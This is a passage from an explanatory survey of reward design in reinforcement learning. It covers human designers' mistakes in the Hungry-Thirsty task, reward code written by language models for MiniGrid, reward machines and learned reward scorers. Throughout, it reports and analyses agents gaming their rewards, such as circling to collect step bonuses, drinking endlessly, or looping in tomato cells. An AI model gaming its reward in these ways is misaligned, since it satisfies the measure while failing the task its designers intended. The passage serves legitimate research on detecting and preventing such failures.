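The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so that failures of learning could not affect the result. They counted a reward as valid if that policy kept the agent fed as often as the best policy for the true metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners, which are nine steps apart in the smaller grid. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least this hardest layout.

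Overfitting was common too. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one of these algorithms, an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger (4 steps per episode). By this test, 15 of 22 participants overfitted. For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

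This test is looser than the formal definition, which also requires the final reward to do better in the participant's own setup, so some participants may just have chosen a worse reward. The test also compares each final choice with a few alternatives on three algorithms, which gives it several chances to do worse. The 15 out of 22 result is therefore better evidence that people discard good rewards than that they tune rewards to an algorithm.

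### Why the best policy is to drink for ever

Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the maximum, that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. The agent then never eats, so its true score is zero.

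A rough calculation shows why. Ignore discounting, and assume that thirst strikes at the end of a step unless the agent has just drunk. An agent that drinks on every step is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Now suppose that the food is nine steps away and the agent goes back and forth:

1. It walks to the food and earns 0.3 on each step until thirst strikes. It arrives still able to eat on only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of trips. On the others it has to turn back, hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step.
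2. If it arrives, it eats for ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty. Nine of them earn 1 and the last earns −0.35, for a total of 8.65.
3. It walks back hungry and thirsty, which costs 9, and earns 0.3 for drinking.

A successful trip earns 2.7 + 8.65 − 9 + 0.3 = 2.65 in 29 steps, or 0.09 per step. That is already less than drinking earns, and an average failed trip loses about 4. The same calculation for the shortest distance, and for a reward from another participant, P23, gives these averages per step:

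| Reward | Drinking on every step | Back and forth, 3 steps apart | Back and forth, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

P23's reward works when the food is close and fails when it is far away, as Booth and colleagues also found. P25's reward produces a near tie at three steps, where a small change in the order in which the program updates hunger and thirst would favour drinking.

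With P25's other three numbers unchanged and the food nine steps away, the second number would have to be below about −0.3 for fetching food to be worthwhile, so making it slightly negative would not have been enough. A designer can't see this threshold by looking at the four states, because it depends on how long the agent spends in each of them.

P20 made a different kind of mistake. By the same calculation, both of P20's rewards favour eating over endless drinking even at nine steps, so the poor score came from DDQN failing to learn from the submitted reward. This may have happened because the reward's numbers were much larger.

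### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues analysed what the participants said while they worked and found that 83% set reward values by judging how good each state was, as P25 did. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. A learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, so a modest reward on every step can outweigh a large one that is hard to reach, as with the repeated key bonus in DoorKey.

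Booth and colleagues consider this habit the main cause of the invalid rewards. The link is plausible, and the calculation for P25 shows how it can happen, but the evidence is what people said, not an experiment that changed how they thought about rewards. Knowing that rewards accumulate didn't always prevent the mistake. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but P23's own reward gave 0.5 for that state.

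People seem to use rewards in a similar way when they teach. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. Their choices looked more like comments on the action just taken than like incentives for a learner that maximises its total reward. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, develops the same contrast. If a reward means "well done", it makes sense to give one after the agent drinks, and it would be odd for the agent to respond by drinking for ever.

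Rating states also mixes means with ends, a problem that Marklund and colleagues analyse in theory. Water matters in this task only because it allows the agent to eat, but a person asked how good it is not to be thirsty will naturally say quite good. The best reward in Singh and colleagues' search gives 1 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, values that nobody rating the states would have chosen. The agent was fed so rarely that this difference may not have mattered much.

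### One small task and mostly students

The study covers a single domain, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates. A professional would have more than an hour and would probably test the agent in more layouts. The program drew a new layout at random for each agent, and only 4 of the 12 possible layouts exposed the mistake by putting food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of those four. The bonus also depended on how well the trained agent scored, which gave participants little reason to worry about layouts the test might not include.

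The task was unusually easy in other ways. It had four numbers to set, a metric that everyone knew and a true reward that worked without changes. Designers in robotics usually have none of these advantages.

Experienced designers make related mistakes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Two scripted policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, each earned at least 75% of the available reward on tasks meant to teach walking and crawling. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to students working under time pressure, though it doesn't show how often published rewards fail or that their designers were rating states.

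### Comparing a reward with a human ranking

A designer who finds it hard to predict what a reward will lead to may still be able to say which of two recordings shows better behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to check a reward before any training. A person ranks some trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in an episode, and a program ranks the same trajectories by their return. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

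(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1. If the two rankings agree on five of six pairs and there are no ties, the result is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

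Adding a potential-based bonus leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state. Unlike the angle between two rewards, the coefficient doesn't require anyone to write down the true reward.

Muslimani and colleagues tested it in the 4×4 Hungry-Thirsty world with 11 practitioners. The participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and had to choose the better of two rewards, four times under each of three conditions:

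| What participants saw | Share of correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward stayed fed more often. With the rewards alone, 55% of participants did no better than guessing. They also took about twice as long on average as with the coefficient, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

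Rewards can be hard to choose because changing just one value can greatly affect the result. Agents trained on [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] finished with an average of 31.6 steps without hunger per episode. When the reward for being hungry but not thirsty was raised from 0 to 1.5, the average was only 1.2. P25 got this same reward wrong.

The experiment was a favourable test because the "expert" ranking came from the true metric, so it contained no human errors, and participants chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own. The coefficient can also miss a loophole that none of the ranked trajectories uses. To catch P25's mistake, the sample would need to include a trajectory in which the agent stays at the water. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

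The amount of data needed is uncertain. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 with those from 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably better than chance which reward would train the preferred agent. The difference in data is smaller than it looks, because a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairwise comparisons. Researchers who already have a reference reward can compare other rewards with it and need no human judgements, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do on 500 trajectories in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*.

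In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had compared pairs of trajectories, and all eleven practitioners could see the returns of the trajectories in each pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

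The difference was statistically significant but rests on very few people. The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 0.20. With five people, this means that one reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. Tuning also remained laborious. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

Other researchers propose methods that do more of the designer's work. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the terms of a reward from the outcomes people say they want, not from intermediate behaviour, and sets the weights by asking people to compare options. In Hungry-Thirsty, that would presumably mean rewarding the agent for being fed and leaving thirst out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward a person has already written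 and corrects it using their preferences between trajectories. Booth and colleagues see their own results as support for a similar approach, inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

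## Reward code written by language models

A language model can take over much of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed in human designers. It writes a reward function as a short program, a training run tests the program, and the model revises it based on the results. This works well on some MiniGrid tasks. But language models also make the familiar human mistake of adding small rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly until they total more than the reward for completing the task.

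### From a task description to a reward function

In the MiniGrid experiments of Wang and colleagues, the language model receives a description of the task, a list of the information its code may use and some formatting rules. It writes a Python function, which the training program calls after every step. The function takes what the agent sees, the agent's last action, the task's own reward and some extra facts, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It returns the reward on which the agent trains. The model can, but need not, make the function store information until the end of the episode, for example that the agent has already picked up the key, so that it rewards each achievement only once.

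Before training starts, the program runs the function on dummy inputs, and the model gets up to three more attempts if the code fails. This check finds broken code but can't find a badly chosen reward.

The approach became popular in robotics. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated robot's environment, without the reward code. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each. It kept the function whose agent scored best on a separate measure of success, called the fitness function. GPT-4 was then given the winning function and a summary of how much reward each of its terms had given during training, and wrote 16 new versions. The system ran five independent searches per task, each with five rounds, and its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

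*Text2Reward* (2023) used a compact description of the environment instead of its source code, and let people comment on the trained agent's behaviour. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, its reward code did about as well as, or better than, code written by experts.

Eureka's fitness function offers some protection against gaming, because an agent that collects a lot of reward without doing the task gets low fitness, and the search discards that reward function. However, someone has to supply the fitness function, and each task uses it to choose among up to 400 candidates, so an error in it has many chances to affect the choice. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed this requirement by having language models also derive the measure of success from the task description. That saves more work, but a model that misunderstands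 the description could make the same mistake in both the reward and the measure meant to check it. They also found that the average candidate reward fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one.

### Success rates on nine tasks

Wang and colleagues trained PPO agents on nine MiniGrid tasks under five conditions:

- **No shaping**: the agent receives only the task's own reward.
- **One-shot**: the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function once.
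- **Refined**: the model revises its function up to three times, each time after a probe, a trial run of 500 episodes.
- **Hand-written**: a person designs the added rewards.
- **Novelty bonus**: the agent receives extra reward for unfamiliar states, with one untuned weight for all tasks.

Each condition had ten training runs of 3,000 episodes per task, not counting the probes. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes.

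| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
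| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The one-shot result on DoorKey-8×8 is an average over runs that each had their own reward function. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same function, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. An agent's success on this task therefore depended almost entirely on which function the model wrote.

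Refinement brought performance on DoorKey-8×8 close to that achieved with the hand-written reward. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because agents trained for as many episodes as refinement used in total reached 4.7% without shaping and 57.9% with one-shot rewards.

The refined result on KeyCorridor is less reliable. The paper reports several smaller reruns of the same procedure, with three to five runs each, and their averages range from 35% to 71%, all below the 86.7% in the table. The true average is probably also well below 86.7%, although it may still be above the 29.2% for the hand-written reward. On DoorKey-8×8, the reruns all gave between 93% and 100%.

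Shaping did worse than no shaping on LavaGap and FourRooms. In FourRooms the hand-written reward scored 9.5 points below no shaping, about six times the standard error, and only the novelty bonus scored lower, so the failure isn't limited to rewards written by language models. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, so there are no keys or doors for a designer to reward. One-shot rewards also clearly lowered success on both tasks. The shortfalls for refined rewards were smaller and could be due to chance.

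### Flooded rewards, misread interfaces and weak bonuses

Wang and colleagues examined the reward functions from the one-shot condition and found two recurring faults and a rarer one. Their audit is descriptive, so it doesn't establish how common each fault is.

The most damaging fault was reward flooding. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent gamed this specification by learning to walk in circles, and it succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With γ = 0.99 and the default limit of 640 steps, repeatedly circling a 3×3 block is worth about 1.33, while finishing in 20 steps is worth about 1.04, so circling was the better policy under this reward.

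Flooding doesn't always make the wrong behaviour optimal. In another run on the same task, the model's first function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. An agent that picks up the key and then stands still collects almost 1.0 from the holding bonus after discounting, about as much as the reward for completing the task. Finishing promptly still earns slightly more, because the agent also gets the reward for opening the door. But an agent can't learn this until it has reached the goal, and the success rate in this run was 29% after 500 episodes.

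The model then revised this function three times. First it removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which led to a 67% success rate in the next probe. Next it raised the rewards for the key and the door to 0.5 each and added more rewards for exploring, and success rose to 78%. The last version dropped the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for making no progress for 60 steps. An agent trained on it for 3,000 episodes succeeded 99% of the time.

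The second fault was misunderstanding the interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some functions treated the action numbers as compass directions. Others tried to read information that the environment didn't provide. Whether these programming errors lead to gaming depends on what the faulty code rewards. If a function is meant to reward moving left but rewards turning left, an agent can collect the reward by spinning on the spot. The agent is still gaming the reward as written, even though the language model made the mistake.

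Such errors became rare when Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete description of the interface. No accepted function used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. However, an automatic check for these errors can't detect a valid action number used for the wrong purpose.

In the third case, the added rewards were too small to help. This isn't gaming, because an agent that finished the task would still earn more than one that didn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this case is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to learn.

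### A detector that confuses early learning with gaming

To find flooding automatically, Wang and colleagues checked each probe for a mismatch between reward and success. If the average training reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the program reported reward hacking to the language model, which then rewrote the function.

An agent that is learning normally can trigger the same warning. Suppose a function gives 0.5 for the first pickup of the key and 0.5 for the first opening of the door, as the second revision above did. An agent that has learned both steps but hasn't yet found the goal earns 1.0 per episode with a success rate of zero. The best response is to keep training, because the agent has learned most of the solution, but the warning prompts the model to remove the rewards that helped the agent learn those steps.

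The detector uses only two averages, which don't show where the reward came from. A record of how often the agent received each bonus would help separate the cases, since an agent can earn a one-time door reward only once per episode, while a circling agent earns the forward bonus hundreds of times. Eureka already gives its language model a similar record of how much reward each term contributed.

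Wang and colleagues tested the detector by removing it and training three agents per task. Average success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8. They conclude that the detector's false alarms had led the model to spoil good reward functions. They still kept it, partly as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, although success on that task also rose slightly without it, from 21% to 25%.

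Three runs are too few to support this conclusion on their own. The same experiment included a version without a third detector, which looks for stalled learning. That detector needs more than 1,000 episodes to operate, so removing it should have changed nothing in a 500-episode probe. Yet success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. If removing an inactive detector can coincide with a 53-point drop, a 29-point rise may also be chance. In a separate test with up to five runs per setting, Wang and colleagues varied the reward level that triggers the warning. Success on KeyCorridor was 74% with a threshold of 0.3, 53% with 0.5 and 48% with 1.0, but the highest threshold should have done best if false alarms were the main problem.

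The detector raised false alarms on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while rewards ran into the thousands. It warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. The resulting harm is hard to measure. When Wang and colleagues replaced the detector with one that follows the trend in reward, the average score rose from 2,040 to 2,215 on HalfCheetah but fell from 525 to 472 on Hopper, and both changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

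Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *RHyVE* that early results are a poor guide to a reward's quality. They studied a simulated robot arm on a sparse-reward cabinet task. At several points in training, they copied the partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and compared the copies on a common performance measure. While the agent was weak, the ranking of the rewards was unstable or favoured one that gave frequent guidance. Later, a reward closer to the task consistently ranked first.

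Wu and colleagues therefore tried starting with the guiding reward and switching to the task-like reward after a short warm-up. Final success averaged 16%, compared with 2% for agents that used the task-like reward throughout. A longer warm-up gave only 9%. When language models wrote the candidate rewards, the best schedule also depended on the set of candidates. A designer can't simply judge rewards at a fixed point in training, because a useful probe has to last until the agent is competent enough for the differences between rewards to show. When Wang and colleagues tested probe length, KeyCorridor success was 40% with 500-episode probes and 100% with 800-episode probes, though again with only three runs each.

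### Separating feedback from good instructions

Refinement gives the language model several advantages at once. It gets further attempts, the results of the probes, specific warnings and a general list of common mistakes. The list tells it to avoid rewards on every step, explains the action numbers, and suggests larger bonuses and tracking progress by position. Wang and colleagues took away some of this help to see which parts mattered:

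| What the model saw when revising | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Probe results and the general list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Probe results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the general list accounts for most of the improvement. On both tasks, the further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance. The list names mistakes and also gives advice on writing a good MiniGrid reward, so much of the apparent self-debugging by the model may come from the people who wrote the list.

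A stricter comparison gave the one-shot condition the same help in advance. The model received a full description of the interface and the list of mistakes before writing anything, and one agent trained on its first function. A second agent trained on the refined version of that same function. The experiment used three language models, two tasks and ten pairs of runs for each combination:

| Model | Task | One-shot with full instructions | Refined | Difference (95% interval), points |
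|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

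None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment had little power to detect a benefit, so this doesn't show that refinement is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement helped in four pairs and made no difference in the other six. The significance test ignores ties, and with four remaining pairs the smallest p-value it can produce is 2 in 16, or 0.125. The correction multiplies this by six, giving the 0.75 that the paper reports, so no result with six ties could have been significant.

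In the comparison, good instructions did reduce the need for repair. Haiku's one-shot average on DoorKey-8×8 was 58.3% with the basic prompt and 79.2% with full instructions, and DeepSeek's one-shot results left almost no room for improvement. Another alternative to diagnosis is to select among several functions. When Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three independent functions with the basic prompt and kept the one that did best in a probe, success reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. A small version of Eureka's search, with the same number of model calls and training episodes as refinement, did slightly better than refinement on both tasks, but these differences were also within the range of chance.

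### Reward machines for ordered stages

Free-form code leaves it to the language model to prevent repeated rewards. A reward machine builds some of this protection into the format. It is a diagram of numbered stages in which certain events move the agent from one stage to another, and the designer attaches rewards to these moves. Creus Castanver and colleagues had GPT-4o write such machines along with the code that recognises each event. A second model criticised the drafts, with instructions to check for reward hacking, and a person could step in. The machine that resulted for DoorKey has four stages:

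| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent holds the key | Has key | +0.2 |
| Has key | Agent no longer holds the key | No key | −0.2 |
| Has key | Door is open | Door open | +0.3 |
| Door open | Agent is at the goal | Finished | +1.0 |

The agent receives these rewards on top of the task's own. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the key earns it less than picking up the key once and keeping it. With γ = 0.99, repeating the cycle for ever gives a discounted total of about 0.10, because each penalty comes a step after the reward and is discounted slightly more, while keeping the key gives 0.20. The agent can earn the reward for the door only once, since no event leads back from the third stage, and it must hold the key first.

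Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that a reward machine preserves the best policy of the original task if no loop of stages has a positive total reward and the reward for finishing exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. These conditions discourage endless looping, but they still allow a one-time reward for fetching a useless key, and that reward can make a detour the best route.

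The machine printed for robot-arm tasks breaks the rule about loops, although the paper states that all of its machines satisfy it. This machine gives 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, and deducts 0.4 for letting go. Letting go returns the agent to the first stage, where it can earn the reward for approaching again. Each round gives a net reward of 0.2, so eight rounds earn more than the 1.5 for success. The paper reports no agent that exploited this, but it does say that agents first learned to grasp the object without moving it anywhere, and that a person then had to rescale the rewards.

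The machine can also mishandle the order of events. In UnlockToUnlock, a task with two locked doors, the agent's goal is to pick up a ball. The machine gives 0.3 for entering the last room and 1.0 for taking the ball, but either event moves it to the final stage. An agent that enters the room first therefore loses the machine's 1.0 reward. The task itself still rewards the agent for taking the ball, so the mistake weakens the guidance but doesn't make a wrong behaviour worthwhile.

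People had to correct some machines before training. The first version for UnlockPickup did not allow for the agent dropping the key. If that happened, the machine would have stayed in the stage for holding the key. The agent could not have collected the reward twice, but the description it receives of its current stage would have directed it to open a door with a key it no longer had. For KeyCorridor, the first machine gave too few rewards, and a person suggested adding some for passing through doors. The revised version only moves forwards, so the agent can collect each reward at most once.

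With these machines, agents using DQN solved DoorKey at several sizes, and learned KeyCorridor, BlockedUnlockPickup and UnlockToUnlock almost perfectly. DQN without a machine made no progress on the last three, even with a curiosity bonus. The experiments used three runs per task and up to 10 million steps, far more training than the 3,000 episodes that Wang and colleagues allowed, so the much better results on BlockedUnlockPickup don't prove that machines are superior to free-form code. The agents also benefited from the machine's description of the current stage, not just its rewards. In a separate test on several tasks at once, agents that received the rewards without the description did worse than agents that received both.

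### Progress as a potential

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to write a measure of progress instead of a reward. The model divides a task into stages and writes code that works out the current stage from the state of the world. Progress is the number of completed stages plus a fraction for the current one. The agent then receives

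reward = γ × (new progress) − (old progress) + bonus for success

The first two terms are potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential, so the agent can't accumulate reward by going back and forth. The order of events also doesn't matter in the way it does for a reward machine. If the agent skips a stage, it receives the whole difference in progress at once, and if it later falls back, it loses that difference.

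Zhang and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robot arms without this protection, using a progress score written by a language model directly as the reward on every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell while the total reward continued to rise, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Karwowski and colleagues found in random problems. With potential-based rewards, training was stable and the success rate was much higher.

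The paper's example code, for picking up an object and carrying it to a target, suggests one way this can happen. An object that is nearly at the target can have a progress score of about 2.8, but the code scores a completed task at 1.0. If the agent received the progress score directly as reward, it would earn more by holding the object just short of the target than by finishing. Potential-based shaping removes that incentive, but the agent still loses about 1.8 on the step that completes the task, before the success bonus is added. Wiewiora's result implies that such a misleading potential can slow learning.

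The example contains another mistake of the kind that Wang and colleagues call semantic misunderstanding. To measure how far the robot's hand has moved towards the object, the code should compare the current distance with the distance at the start. It calculates both from the hand's current position, so they are equal until the object moves, and the measured progress stays at zero throughout the first stage, until the hand comes within the distance that counts as close. The code runs without an error and no agent can game this part of it, but this part gives no guidance when the agent first needs it.

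Zhang and colleagues tested only robot arms and say that other domains remain unexplored. In DoorKey, the earlier potential that counts the key and the open door could serve as a progress function. It would depend on facts that Wang and colleagues' interface already exposes or that code can record. The designer would still have to reset the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, because the formula above does not. In the robot experiments, with 500-step episodes and γ = 0.99, the missing reset matters little, because an agent that stopped just short of the target would keep only about 0.02 of its potential.

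## Rewards scored by learned models

A learned scorer is a neural network that takes an agent's behaviour as input and outputs a number, which the training program uses as a reward. The designer therefore does not have to write a rule for every kind of behaviour. But while designers can read reward code to look for loopholes, they can hardly do this with a neural network, so they often discover a scorer's mistakes only when an agent exploits them.

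### Learning from comparisons and from instructions

One common way to train a scorer uses comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for one, sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The scorer gives each step a reward, and the training method assumes that the choice depends on the difference between the two totals, R₁ and R₂:

P(first trajectory preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If the network assigns total rewards of 3 and 1 to two trajectories, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will prefer the first 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

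A learned model can also score how well the agent's behaviour matches an instruction. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, turns a picture of the agent into a list of numbers and does the same for the instruction. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. This method needs no human judgements, but MiniGrid's coloured shapes look unlike the photographs such models usually learn from. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues used CLIP without further training as the reward, agents made no progress on DoorKey or UnlockToUnlock.

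### Why training finds the scorer's mistakes

A scorer that is right on average can still be badly wrong about the policy it ranks first. Suppose that a number of policies all succeed in exactly half of their episodes, so that each has a true value of 0.5. The scorer estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score is then too high, and increasingly so as the number of policies grows:

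| Number of policies | Expected highest score | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The overestimate does no harm here because every policy is equally good, but it matters when policies differ. If one of the 100 policies succeeds 60% of the time and the rest 50%, the scorer ranks the best one first in only about 8% of cases.

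Selection still helps on average in this example. If the true values varied as much as the errors, about half of the winner's apparent advantage would be real. The true score falls only if the largest errors overrate bad behaviour, which is likely with learned scorers for two reasons. The scorer was trained on ordinary behaviour, so its errors tend to be largest on behaviour unlike its training data. The errors are also systematic, so a scorer that overrates standing next to a door will do so every time, and an agent can stand there for the rest of the episode.

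Each reinforcement learning update favours actions that scored well, including those that scored well by mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises what Gao and colleagues found when they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold score rose roughly in proportion to √K, where K measures how far training had moved the policy from its starting point, and then declined. Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

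### Preference-learned rewards in grid-worlds

Learned rewards can work well in small grid-worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), an agent in an 8×8 grid-world learned an optimal policy from ratings of whole episodes on a four- or six-level scale. The test was favourable because a reward model generated the ratings and the agent only had to estimate its parameters. Real people's ratings may not fit such a model.

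The tomato world produced worse results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes agents trained there on a reward function learned from scratch using simulated preferences between whole episodes. After 1,800 preferences, the learned function rewarded the agent for entering any tomato cell, so the agent looped in one of them. This mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary episodes, an agent that waters more tomatoes also enters more tomato cells. The true return rose and fell as the researchers added preferences, because small changes in the reward function caused large changes in behaviour, as the polytope account would predict.

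Some researchers replace the human judge with a language model. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) gives the model short summaries of two trajectories from MiniGrid's Unlock task and asks which is better. In one sample summary, the agent reached the gate after 500 steps and dropped the key 67 times. The language model can mark an agent down for repeatedly picking up and dropping the key only if the summary includes that count.

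*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) had language models rank states in grid-worlds and trained a scorer on the rankings. In most cases, agents learned better when rewarded for the change in score between consecutive states than for the score itself. Rewarding the change resembles potential-based shaping, so it keeps the agent from repeatedly collecting the same scoring error, but it doesn't make the ranking more accurate. With the two less reliable language models, every method failed on the tasks with locked doors.

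### Two faults of similarity scores

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested instruction-based scorers in three settings:

- **MiniGrid's "Go to seq"**: the agent must visit at least three objects in the right order, in a 3×3 arrangement of rooms.
- **Crafter**: a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent collects food and water and makes tools.
- **Montezuma's Revenge**: an Atari game known for its rare rewards.

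In each setting, the agent had a list of written instructions, and a scorer rewarded it for behaviour that resembled the current instruction. One scorer, Pixl2R, used only the latest frame, while the other, ELLM-, used changes in the scene over several steps. The researchers fine-tuned both on expert play, with 80,000 examples each for MiniGrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

They identify two faults in cosine similarity. In *state entanglement*, the scorer fails to distinguish instructions that share words but lead to different outcomes, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". In *composition insensitivity*, it doesn't account for whether the agent has completed every part of an instruction, or in what order. For example, it might reward an agent told to pick up a tool and fix a machine for only picking up the tool.

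To test for these faults, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and spoiled one half of each pair. They played the trajectory backwards or added "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two pairs together, then swapped the order of the two parts or removed some of the content in either the trajectory or the instruction. The spoiled pairs still got high similarity scores, even though the scorers had been trained on similar pairs as examples of what not to reward. One of these tests is doubtful, because if the trajectory contains two tasks and the instruction includes only the first, the agent has followed the instruction and a high score may be correct.

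The original scorers also moved on to the next instruction once the agent's similarity scores for the current one added up to 2.0. An agent whose behaviour scored 0.4 on every step could therefore reach this total in five steps without completing the instruction, as long as 0.4 was above the scorer's minimum.

A *false positive reward* is a reward for behaviour that didn't fulfil the instruction, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for behaviour that did. Huang and colleagues found both in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large areas of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. In MiniGrid, the scorers often failed to reward the agent for reaching its target.

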